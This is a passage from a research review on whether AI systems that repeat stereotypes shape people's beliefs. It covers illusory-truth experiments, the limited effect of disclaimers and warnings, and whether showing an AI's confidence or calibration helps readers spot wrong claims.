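The gains are small, but they are larger than the logarithmic curve predicts. A slope of about b = 0.33 best fits the averages in Hassan and Barber's second experiment. With that slope, someone who had heard "women are nurturing" 100 times would gain less than 0.01 points from hearing it once more, whereas the first experiment on stereotypes found a gain of 0.21. The most likely explanation is that old exposures fade, so a recent one has more effect than dozens from years ago.

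The experiment may have measured how fresh a stereotype was in people's minds. If so, the gain in perceived truth would shrink unless something kept refreshing it. Mattavelli and colleagues tested people immediately after the exposure, so they could not tell whether the gain lasted. For other kinds of statement, some of the gain does last. Ye and colleagues put the average effect at 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) when more than a week separated exposure and test. Someone who uses a search engine every day would go less than a week between exposures.

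### Why stereotyping can come to seem less wrong

Repetition also softened moral judgments. In the second experiment on real stereotypes, another 90 people rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group. The average was 44.2 for new stereotypes and 42.1 for repeated ones (|d_z| = 0.27). Psychologists call this the moral-repetition effect, in which people condemn an unethical act less after encountering it repeatedly.

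Effron, who has studied the effect with other kinds of wrongdoing, suggests two reasons for it. People's initial anger fades, and they mistake what is familiar for what is common, which makes the behaviour seem more acceptable. With stereotypes, repetition may also make people think a generalisation is true, so that relying on it seems more defensible. Mattavelli and colleagues could not test this third explanation because they had different people rate truth and wrongness.

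The evidence is weak. The researchers calculated that the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if repetition affects these moral judgments as if it doesn't. Participants had also just read about the harm of judging people by stereotypes, including positive ones. Few people read such a warning before using a search engine.

People may give a statement a low truth rating partly because it offends them. If repetition dulls the offence, their ratings can rise even though their private belief hasn't changed. This should matter little for "Italians are family-oriented", but it could account for much of any increase in ratings that researchers find with insults.

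### Hostile stereotypes

All of these experiments used flattering stereotypes. In 2024, Mattavelli and colleagues knew of no study that compared flattering and hostile stereotypes, and no experiment on repeating hostile ones, such as "women are bad at math", appears to have been published since. The researchers suggest that familiarity alone may not be enough to make people accept a claim that breeds mistrust. In related research on statements about unknown individuals, repetition was more likely to increase belief in favourable statements than in unfavourable ones.

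An experiment on political posters gives another reason to expect a weaker effect. In *Effects of Message Repetition and Negativity on Credibility Judgments and Political Attitudes*, Ernst, Kühne and Wirth (2017) showed 205 people posters for an invented Swiss vote on gene technology. Every poster made the same factual claim, that 90 genetically engineered drugs help against 153 known diseases in Switzerland. The neutral version called on voters to support research. The negative version attacked the Green Party and showed a woman in a wheelchair with her hands in front of her face. Each participant saw one of the two versions once, three times or six times, then rated the claim's credibility from 1 to 7.

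| Times seen | Neutral poster | Attacking poster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| 6 | 4.55 | 3.85 |

After six showings, the claim was significantly less credible on the attacking poster than on the neutral one. Ernst and colleagues argue that people pay closer attention to attacks and so notice sooner that someone is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe a similar reaction in a study by Koch and Zerback, whose participants read an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The more often he repeated that microcredits had reduced poverty, the less they trusted him, which counteracted the gain in credibility from repetition.

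The poster experiment had only 27 to 39 people in each group, and it did not concern anyone's ethnicity or sex. If hostile stereotypes do behave like attacking posters, a politician who kept disparaging migrants would eventually lose credibility because listeners would see his motive. People who think that machines have no motives may be slower to suspect one behind a search suggestion. A machine could therefore repeat a hostile claim more times than a human speaker could before people became suspicious. This is speculation, but an experiment could test it.

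Hostile stereotypes may also do harm even if no one comes to believe them. In the experiments in *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* (2024), participants read positive or negative stereotypes about two groups, then interacted with players from those groups. The researchers propose that a stereotype shapes what people learn from such interactions, whether or not they agree with it, and that they form their own preferences as a result. They studied the content of the stereotypes, not how often people encountered them.

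People can repeat a stereotype to themselves by using it to make guesses about others. William Cox, Xizhou Xie and Patricia Devine had more than 1,000 people read social media profiles and decide whether the men in them were gay or straight. In an account from UW–Madison, Cox compares making such guesses to rehearsing multiplication tables and says the assumptions get stronger with practice, even without real evidence for them. If he is right, a stereotype picked up from a chatbot could continue to strengthen long after the chat ends.

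### Whether repetition builds a source's authority

Repeating a claim makes people believe it more even when no authority supports it, and may also make its source seem more authoritative. Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach (2026), in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, paired 40 statements with 40 individuals and repeated half of the statements. The 90 participants rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who had made them as more credible. In a second experiment with 65 participants, this credibility carried over to new statements from the same people.

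A third experiment, with 180 participants, did not replicate the effect when participants had not first rated the truth of the statements. The fourth and largest, with 435 participants, found the effect regardless of which task participants did while they saw the statements and sources together. On balance, the evidence favours a real effect, though all the sources were people, not machines.

If the effect extends to claims made by machines, familiarity could raise a reader's belief in the repeated claims and also her trust in the machine. In a hypothetical example, a reader judges a chatbot by how plausible its answers seem, and gives its claims about social groups an average credence of 0.50. Repetition raises that average to 0.55, so she concludes that the chatbot is right 55 per cent of the time. She then gives a credence of 0.55 to a claim she has never seen before because the chatbot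 made it, although she has no new evidence that the chatbot is more reliable.

Repetition by one source seems to work as well as repetition by several. In their second experiment, Pillai and Fazio showed each headline beside a photograph of the person who had supposedly shared it. Headlines that one person had shared three times received an average truth rating of 3.81 out of 6, compared with 3.79 for those that three people had each shared once and 3.66 for new ones. A third experiment, in which the three people also used different wordings, gave almost the same result. Although the researchers had asked the 229 participants in the second experiment to pay attention to who shared what, the participants remembered this poorly. On average, they thought that 1.9 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and that 2.1 had shared the headlines that came from three. A single chatbot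 that repeats a claim may therefore be about as persuasive as several people who make the same claim, even if its repetitions are not independent evidence.

A machine can gain or lose authority through what it repeats only if people remember that it was the source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory in *Who—or What—Told You?* with 101 German speakers, who imagined they were preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read descriptions of six websites, three with content by AI and three with content by humans. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a mock screenshot of one of the sites. In a surprise test, they had to say which site each statement had come from, or that it was new.

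A participant can name the right kind of site by luck, so the researchers used a model that separates memory from guessing. Suppose that she recognises a statement from an AI site but does not remember which site it was. The probability that she names one of the AI sites is then

d + (1 − d)a

The parameter d is the probability that a participant remembers that an AI wrote a text, and a is the probability that she guesses "AI" when she doesn't remember. Metzger and colleagues estimated a at 0.51 and d at 0.00, with a standard error of 0.06. Participants therefore did no better than chance at identifying AI-written texts. For the human sites, the probability of remembering the category was 0.12. This is significantly above zero, but it means that participants named the right kind of site only about 55 per cent of the time.

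This does not show that AI authorship is especially forgettable, because participants hardly remembered the individual sites either, and nobody had asked them to pay attention to sources. Readers also have little reason to care who wrote trivia about volleyball. They might pay more attention to the source of a claim about migrants.

If people forget that an AI made a claim, their opinion of AI can no longer affect how they judge the claim. A reader who rejects a stereotype because it came from a chatbot may later find the claim familiar without remembering where she read it or why she doubted it. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Henkel and Mattson in which repetition raised belief even though participants knew the source was unreliable. Ye and colleagues note that information about a source's reliability may help only if people recall it when they judge the claim.

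People are also unlikely to correct for the effect of repetition. In three experiments with 463 participants, *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (Mattavelli, Bena and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect repetition to sway them less than it does, and that they misjudge its effect on themselves more than on others.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied both the repetition of prejudiced claims and whether they were attributed to an AI or a human. Gallegos and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues varied the source label, but they did not repeat the claims or study prejudiced ones. The experiments on stereotypes varied repetition but did not present a machine as the source. Adding the two effects together would be a mistake if attributing a claim to a machine changes how repetition affects belief.

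Repeated exposure might make stereotypes seem true, but the effect may depend on whether people take them as facts or opinions. In the first experiment by Riesthuis and Woods, 181 people sorted statements into facts and opinions by their wording, then rated the truth of repeated and new statements from 1 to 7. False factual statements averaged 3.84 when new and 4.33 when repeated. Opinions, such as "Walter Hunt was a brilliant inventor who created the safety pin", averaged 3.99 when new and 3.93 when repeated. The average for repeated opinions was 3.78 when the researchers counted only those that participants had recognised as opinions. In the third experiment, participants sorted the statements by topic instead, and repetition raised belief in opinions as well.

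In the first experiment, everyone saw the same statements repeated and the same statements new, so some of the differences may come from the statements themselves. But if the pattern holds, a reader who takes "men suppress their feelings" as her neighbour's opinion may be somewhat protected from finding it truer when she hears it again, while a reader who takes it as a machine's finding would not be.

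To test this, researchers could show one group prejudiced claims with an AI label and another group the same claims with a human label, and repeat half of the claims in each group. The quantity of interest is

(R_AI − N_AI) − (R_H − N_H)

where R is the mean rating of repeated claims, N is the mean rating of new ones, and the subscripts stand for the AI and human labels. If the result is zero, the label and repetition act separately. If it is positive, repetition does more for a claim when people think it comes from a machine.

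Such differences take many participants to detect. Suppose that repetition has an effect of d_z = 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the AI label. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference of 0.15, each group would need about

2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 700 people

The first experiment on real stereotypes had 60 participants. A useful version would include both hostile and flattering claims, show some of them often enough to make people suspicious of a human source, and test people again after a few weeks, when they may have forgotten the label.

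Researchers cannot avoid the expense of human participants by using language models instead. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users, showed them the same statement in five news feeds, and then asked them to rate that statement and new ones. The 336,000 ratings showed a different pattern for each model. Gemma rated repeated statements as truer, much as people do, while Qwen rated them higher on everything, including how interesting and important they were. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth, and Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but lower in other respects. These results are not evidence about people, and a researcher who simulated participants could get almost any answer by choosing the model.

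Ethics may be one reason nobody has run the experiment with people. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, partly so that participants would not leave with false beliefs. If the hypothesis is right, repeating hostile claims about real groups to 1,400 people would lead some of them to believe the claims a little more. The researchers would need to tell participants at the end which claims lacked support, and check some weeks later that the claims' familiarity had not undone the correction.

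## Whether disclaimers and warnings protect belief

Researchers who show people false claims usually tell them afterwards that the claims were false. Companies that run chatbots mostly warn people beforehand with a disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A disclaimer is a general notice that doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A company could also state how often its AI makes mistakes, or attach a veracity cue, which marks a single claim as true or false. A correction also marks a specific claim, but only after people have read it and perhaps believed it.

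Disclaimers have done little in most experiments, while cues about particular claims have often worked. Few of these experiments concerned claims about social groups.

### Doubting the right claims

A warning improves discernment only if it makes people doubt false claims more than true ones. Suppose that whenever a warning makes a reader doubt a claim, her credence in it falls by k. If she comes to doubt a share f of the false claims and a share t of the true ones, her discernment rises by

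k(f − t)

If her discernment starts at 0.30 and k is 0.20, doubting 80 per cent of the false claims but only 10 per cent of the true ones raises it to 0.44, while doubting every claim leaves it at 0.30. (These figures are invented.)

With a disclaimer or a stated error rate, f and t will be about equal unless the reader can work out which claims are wrong. With a veracity cue, someone else has already identified the wrong claims, so she only has to notice the cue and trust it. A correction must also undo a belief she may already have formed.

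A warning about bias can also make people less likely to trust a fair model, as it did in an experiment by Gaba and colleagues that Vicente and Matute (2026) cite.

### When people can see the error

Vicente and Matute's three experiments are the most detailed tests of whether warnings prevent bias inheritance. They used the same tissue-sample task as the earlier experiments, with a simulated AI that always misclassified one kind of sample. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI.

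In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but received no advice from the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

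| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 13% |
| First: no information (59) | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning (100) | 17% | 14% |
| Second: no warning (98) | 30% | 28% |
| Third: general warning (81) | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning (84) | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning, never had AI (78) | 4% | 6% |

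Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that developers should emphasise an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The averages were consistent with this, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and only in the second half of the phase with AI. In an earlier study using a different task, Kim and Song found no difference between the same two wordings, although either one made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than no information did.

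Participants also estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7 per cent of the time. The group given no information came closest, at 22 per cent, yet followed the bad advice most often. The "20% wrong" group guessed 27 per cent and the "80% correct" group guessed 35 per cent. So people can have a fairly accurate idea of an AI's overall error rate and still not know when to distrust it. An overall percentage doesn't show that this AI was always right about most samples and always wrong about one kind. A chatbot could likewise answer 95 per cent of questions correctly and make most of its mistakes about ethnic groups.

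The general warning helped in the second experiment (p = 0.005). In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice, and warned users made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone. After the advice stopped, the warned group's error rate no longer differed significantly from that of the unaided group, but the unwarned group's did. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning reduced inheritance.

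That inference is shaky because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly either. The warned group's rate was 15 per cent, halfway between the unwarned group's 24 and the unaided group's 6. The difference between the warned and unaided groups was significant before correction for multiple comparisons (t = 2.08, p ≈ 0.04), but not after. The best estimate is that the warning removed about half of the inherited bias, with a wide margin of error. Warned participants repeated the AI's error less often than unwarned participants in all three experiments, by 9 to 14 percentage points, which gives some reassurance that the warning had an effect.

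The warnings did not stop the bias from spreading to new cases. In the second experiment, when samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, participants' choices matched the category the AI had wrongly favoured in 59 per cent of cases with the warning and 66 per cent without it. The difference was not significant, and the first experiment gave a similar result. If the same holds in hiring, a warning would help borderline applicants least.

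In the first experiment, information about accuracy made no difference to how people classified the samples that the AI got right. This could mean that the information made people more discerning, or that it made them distrust all of the AI's advice. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. People who worked alone made few errors on most samples, so a participant who ignored the AI completely would also have done very well.

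### From tissue samples to social groups

Someone who doubts an AI's diagnosis in this task can look at the cells. A recruiter who doubts a program's low score for a woman can reread the application but can't learn from it whether the woman will do the job well. A reader who doubts a claim that men suppress their feelings has even less to check it against. A warning that works by making people check should therefore work less well for most claims about social groups.

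People who already half believe a stereotype have less reason to suspect an error when an AI repeats it, even after a warning that it can make errors. But many people don't want to be prejudiced, so a warning about bias against women might make them more careful than a warning about tissue samples would.

The recruiters and bankers in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one despite a warning. But the experiment had no group that used the discriminatory AI without a warning, so the warning's effect is unknown. Vicente and Matute cite research by Kupfer and colleagues on AI in personnel selection as evidence that telling people about errors does not necessarily stop them from following bad recommendations.

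### What readers do with a disclaimer

*Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes three experiments by Henestrosa and Joachim Kimmerle, also published as *Always Check Important Information!*. All three tested disclaimers on readers of science articles, who had no easy way to check what they read.

In the first study, 341 German speakers read a short disclaimer introducing AI that writes text. It gave either a basic description of the technology, its strengths or its weaknesses. They then read two excerpts about climate change, supposedly written by an AI. Participants rated the credibility of the more neutral excerpt at an average of 5.90 out of 7 after reading about the strengths and 5.65 after reading about the weaknesses. The disclaimers made no significant difference to the credibility of the text overall. Words such as "terrifying" and "shocking" had a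 much larger effect, lowering credibility by about a point.

The third experiment, with 512 German speakers, included a group that saw no introduction. Again the disclaimers did not significantly change the credibility of the text, but participants who had read about the AI's weaknesses rated its author more credible. When the article named an AI as its only author, the author's credibility averaged 5.66 out of 7 after that disclaimer and 5.25 with no introduction. The researchers point to work by Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people relied more on a decision aid after learning why it might err, even when the aid didn't deserve their trust. People who know little about a technology may take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty.

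The second experiment is the most relevant to prejudice. In it, 409 Americans read an article about the harm done by shaming fat people. Before and after, they completed a "fat phobia" scale of 14 pairs of opposites, such as "lazy" and "industrious", which measures how strongly people ascribe such traits to a social group. Average scores fell by about 0.19 points on a five-point scale, so either prejudice declined or participants wanted to appear less prejudiced.

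| Supposed author | Fall after a basic introduction | Fall after a warning about AI's limitations |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| AI, with revisions by a human | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The warning was associated with a smaller fall for one author and a larger fall for the other, so there is no sign that it made the article less persuasive overall. It did make the AI seem less credible when no human was involved. As with the labels on news articles, readers thought less of the author but did not clearly respond differently to the text. The results might differ for an article that encouraged prejudice, but they give no reason to expect a disclaimer to cancel its effect.

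Many participants could not recall the disclaimer minutes or even moments after reading it. In the first experiment, 284 of the 625 people who had passed the other checks chose the wrong description of what the introduction had emphasised, though some of them had reasonably taken a plain definition of AI as praise. In the third, 154 of 665 failed a more specific test. Henestrosa and Kimmerle excluded these people, so the weak effects come from readers who had taken in the message. Someone who sees the same line under a chatbot's answers every day probably pays it less attention than these readers did.

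The experiments show that disclaimers do little to lower trust, but they did not test whether disclaimers help people tell true claims from false ones. None of the articles was deliberately false, so a reader with perfect discernment would not have found them less credible after a warning. To test discernment, researchers would have to include both true and false claims.

### Influence that people do not notice

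Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether warnings protect people from a subtler influence, an AI that completes their sentences. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that they ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. A language model offered some of them phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

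These participants ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift was larger than among people who only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, so the arguments alone do not explain it. It also occurred among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants before the task that the AI was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. Because participants were divided among four topics and several conditions, the experiment could have missed a small protective effect, but the researchers had expected a noticeable one.

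According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. A warning is of little use to people who think it applies to others or to other suggestions. By contrast, 93 per cent of warned participants in Vicente and Matute's second experiment said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, compared with 82 per cent of unwarned participants.

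Writing may also turn the AI's opinion into the writer's own. The researchers mention that people may infer what they think from what they have written, or adjust their opinion to match it. Either process would protect the new opinion from a warning about the machine, because the writer now sees the opinion as their own. The researchers did not test these explanations, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that there is still no detailed understanding of how biased suggestions bring new ideas into a text.

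All of this concerns opinions about policy, and it is less certain that a writing assistant could spread beliefs about women or men in the same way. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier findings on whether an AI's bias carries over into people's writing as mixed. It presents a laboratory experiment in which students write career plans with either a gender-biased assistant or a neutral one. The experiment has no warning condition and examines what students write, not what they believe.

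### Warnings that take away a machine's impartiality

People can resist an AI's persuasion better when they are warned which way it leans politically. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. One of the six misconceptions was that immigrants take jobs from domestic workers. ChatGPT tried to persuade each participant of the view most academic economists hold.

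Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among people who had read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. A stronger warning, which also linked the head of OpenAI to that party, reduced the fall to 0.86, 28 per cent less than with no warning (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice that AI models have biases but that did not mention their direction.

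Such a warning removes one of the main reasons for trusting a machine, the assumption that it is neutral. People still engaged with the chatbot, and those who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than the others. In a conversation, people can object to each point as it comes, whereas someone finishing a sentence has little opportunity to argue with the software suggesting the next words. This may be why these warnings worked and those of Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not.

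If the economists are right, the warnings made people's beliefs less accurate, because the chatbot in this experiment was correcting errors. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34 per cent of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the stronger warning. Telling a reader that chatbots are politically slanted could protect her from a prejudiced claim. It could also help her to keep believing one, if she dismisses a chatbot that correctly tells her a claim about migrants exaggerates the evidence.

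### Marking one claim at a time

Research on repeated claims also suggests that general warnings do little. Ye and colleagues found that the repetition effect averaged 0.34 in experiments where participants were warned, before they first saw the statements, that some might be false, and 0.44 in experiments without that warning. This gap was not significant after the researchers accounted for other differences between the experiments. Warnings just before the final truth ratings did not help either (0.38 with a warning, 0.37 without).

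These comparisons are between different experiments, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns warnings at random. Jalbert and colleagues ran such an experiment and found that a warning reduced the effect if people read it before the statements, but not if they read it afterwards. Ye and colleagues suggest that early warnings add little when participants are already judging whether each statement is true, as they were in many experiments.

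Asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first see it seems to be more effective than any general warning. The small repetition effect that remained was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.23, so repetition may have had no effect. That estimate rests on 78 effect sizes, far more than the estimates for particular veracity cues. Judging truth may make people draw on what they already know and rely less on how easy the statement is to process. But the protection seems to fade after about two days. A reader who once asked herself whether men suppress their feelings may need to ask again the next time the suggestion appears. Judging truth also improves discernment only if people have seen false claims more often than true ones, because repetition raises belief in both.

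Cues that a particular claim was false reversed the effect of repetition to −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03), so people rated repeated claims as slightly less true than new ones. The effect was 0.43 without cues and 0.70 with cues that a claim was true. These averages are not adjusted for other differences between the experiments, and Ye and colleagues treat the reversal as a description of existing studies.

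The kind of cue seems to matter a great deal. The table gives the change in the repetition effect with each kind. (The paper does not spell out that these figures are changes from having no cue, but they average about −0.7, which matches the overall difference between false cues and none.)

| Cue that a claim was false | Change in the repetition effect | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "disputed" | 0.04 (−0.29 to 0.38) | 5 |
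| Wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 (−0.87 to −0.29) | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 (−0.95 to −0.50) | 16 |
| Feedback straight after the claim | −0.91 (−1.44 to −0.39) | 2 |
| Feedback after all the claims | −1.12 (−1.51 to −0.73) | 7 |

One study can contribute several effect sizes, so some of these rows are based on very few studies. The result for labels is especially uncertain. Ye and colleagues describe research in which the label "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" had little impact, while an explicit "false" label removed the repetition effect. Averaging the two kinds of label could hide a real benefit from the "false" label.

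The good result for unreliable sources probably does not apply to chatbots. In some of these experiments, participants learned a simple rule, such as that every statement in a woman's voice was false. Most of a chatbot's statements are true, so readers cannot tell whether a claim is true from a notice that an AI wrote it. They may also forget that the claim came from an AI. In the Chinese experiment on social media posts, such a notice made false posts more credible.

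In the Dutch experiment, a community note attached to a false post about refugees lowered belief in that post. All the posts were false, so the experiment could not show whether readers would also have rejected a true claim wrongly labeled as misleading.

### Why some messages work and others do not

| Message | When people received it | What it identified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning (Vicente and Matute) | Before the advice | Possible errors in AI systems | Fewer inherited errors, with uneven results while the AI was on |
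| Disclaimer (Henestrosa) | Before an article | Weaknesses of AI | No significant effect on the text's credibility |
| Warning or debriefing (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Before or after writing | Bias in the assistant | No reduction in influence |
| Warning of partisan bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Before a conversation | The direction of the bias | Persuasion fell by 23 to 28 per cent |
| Feedback (Ye and colleagues) | After the claim | A particular false claim | Large fall in the repetition effect |

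Timing can't fully explain the difference, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings failed both before and after the task, while feedback has worked well after people read a claim. The feedback told participants that a particular statement was false, whereas the debriefing after the task told participants that an assistant had been biased and left them to work out which of their opinions to revise. That would be hard for anyone who thought the assistant had not influenced them.

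A general warning leaves readers to find the errors themselves, and it seems to have helped most in the task where they could check by looking. Even in that task, the same wording helped in one experiment and hardly at all in another while the AI was on, so chance may account for some of the disagreement between studies. The studies also measure different outcomes, and people may correct a classification error more readily than they give up an opinion on the death penalty, regardless of the warning. Researchers would need to vary a warning's timing and specificity within one experiment, using both claims that people can check and claims that they can't, to find out how much each factor contributes.

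If specificity matters as much as it seems to, prejudiced claims are particularly difficult to correct because some are generic statements, which allow exceptions. A fact-checker can mark an inflated crime figure for migrants as false and give the right one, but she can't just mark "men suppress their feelings" as false. She could instead add the percentages of men and women who say they hide their feelings, if anyone has measured them. The reader could then keep the part of the claim that the evidence supports.

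## Whether showing an AI's uncertainty helps

A chatbot could help readers decide which claims to doubt by showing its level of confidence in each one. A disclaimer cannot do this because it is the same under every answer. Showing confidence would improve readers' judgment only if the chatbot shows lower confidence in false claims and readers understand what it shows. Researchers have tested such displays mostly with medical questions and trivia, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether they change belief in prejudiced claims.

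### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are right. Calibration is the match between its stated confidence and that share. A well-calibrated system is right about 70 per cent of the time when it states 70 per cent confidence, and about 90 per cent of the time when it states 90. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

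ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the average confidence and the accuracy within the band.

A system can be well calibrated without helping readers decide which of its answers to believe. If 60 per cent of its answers are right and it gives every answer 60 per cent confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The usual measure of how well confidence separates the two is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A system that gave 99 per cent confidence to all its right answers and 95 per cent to all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUC but terrible calibration. A reader who noticed this pattern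 could reject every wrong answer.

### A calibrated system that misleads about groups

Suppose that an AI gives 1,000 answers, all with 90 per cent confidence (the figures are invented).

| Subject | Answers | Right | Share right | Error in the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General matters | 950 | 874 | 92% | 2 points too low |
| Social groups | 50 | 26 | 52% | 38 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | None |

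The AI looks perfectly calibrated, but a reader who gives its claims about migrants a credence of 0.90 will be wrong nearly half the time. Breaking the errors down by subject and then averaging them over all the answers gives only 3.8 points, which would hardly reveal the problem. A developer would have to report the figure for social groups separately.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) notes that calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy on average, and that this average can mix easy questions about state capitals with hard ones about the literature on functional analysis. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several, possibly overlapping, groups of questions. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies this standard to text about people, where a score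 could be correct on average across everyone but badly wrong for one sex.

Multicalibration also depends on someone choosing the groups and checking enough answers in each. Fifty answers are enough to reveal an error of 38 points, but two answers about one nationality would show almost nothing. Lowering the AI's confidence on social groups to 52 per cent would make it calibrated, but readers still couldn't tell which 24 of the 50 answers were wrong.

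The developer also needs a standard for what counts as right. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured the calibration of six small open models on sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him", with either "him" or "her" at the end. One model, Falcon3-7B, had a calibration error of 0.08 when it favoured the male pronoun and 0.22 when it favoured the female one. But they counted a prediction as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators associated with the stereotype. A model with a perfect score would therefore be a reliable guide to people's stereotypes, whether or not those stereotypes are true.

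### Hedges, percentages and repeated answers

The simplest way to show uncertainty is a verbal hedge. Some hedges weaken the claim itself, as in "Men sort of suppress their feelings." Others, as in "I think men suppress their feelings," leave the claim unchanged but express less commitment to it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea that hedges can weaken a claim to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that they can make the boundaries of a category fuzzier. The paper also notes that models' hedges often fail to match their internal confidence, meaning the probability that a model assigns to its own answer.

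A percentage looks more exact, but its value depends on how the developer obtains it. The developer can read the model's internal probability or ask the model for a number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking could change the number enough to move an answer across a cut-off.

A developer can also put the same question to a model many times and show how often the answers agree. But agreement measures only consistency, and according to the same paper, repeated sampling can give high confidence to an error the samples share. This is a particular danger with stereotypes, because a model that has learned one from its training text may repeat it in every sample.

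Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) show in *B-score* that agreement among a model's answers can be misleading. When they asked GPT-4o for a random digit in separate chats, it answered 7 about 70 per cent of the time. When they repeated the question within one chat, where the model could draw on its earlier answers, each digit came up about 10 per cent of the time. On hard factual questions, the share of its most frequent answer fell from 68 per cent in separate chats to 39 per cent within one chat. They also found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were biased.

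Readers may not take disagreement among an AI's answers as a warning. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several answers together had no significant effect on how people saw the system, and some users thought conflicting answers showed a breadth of knowledge. A reader who thinks the character of an ethnic group is a matter of opinion might take one prejudiced answer among five as a legitimate point of view.

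### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of its internal confidence a model conveys to users. Each of 301 participants in the United States was given 40 answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, seeing only the question, the answer and the model's explanation.

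The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' usual explanations did little better than chance, at 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy. The study deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Participants might have overestimated the models' accuracy because they were used to better performance, but this would not explain why they were so poor at spotting wrong answers.

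In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only an answer and a confidence statement. A chatbot that follows "men suppress their feelings" with a paragraph about boyhood and hormones could therefore make the claim more convincing without offering any evidence.

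Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by analyzing only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might learn to read such a system better over time, or stop noticing its hedges.

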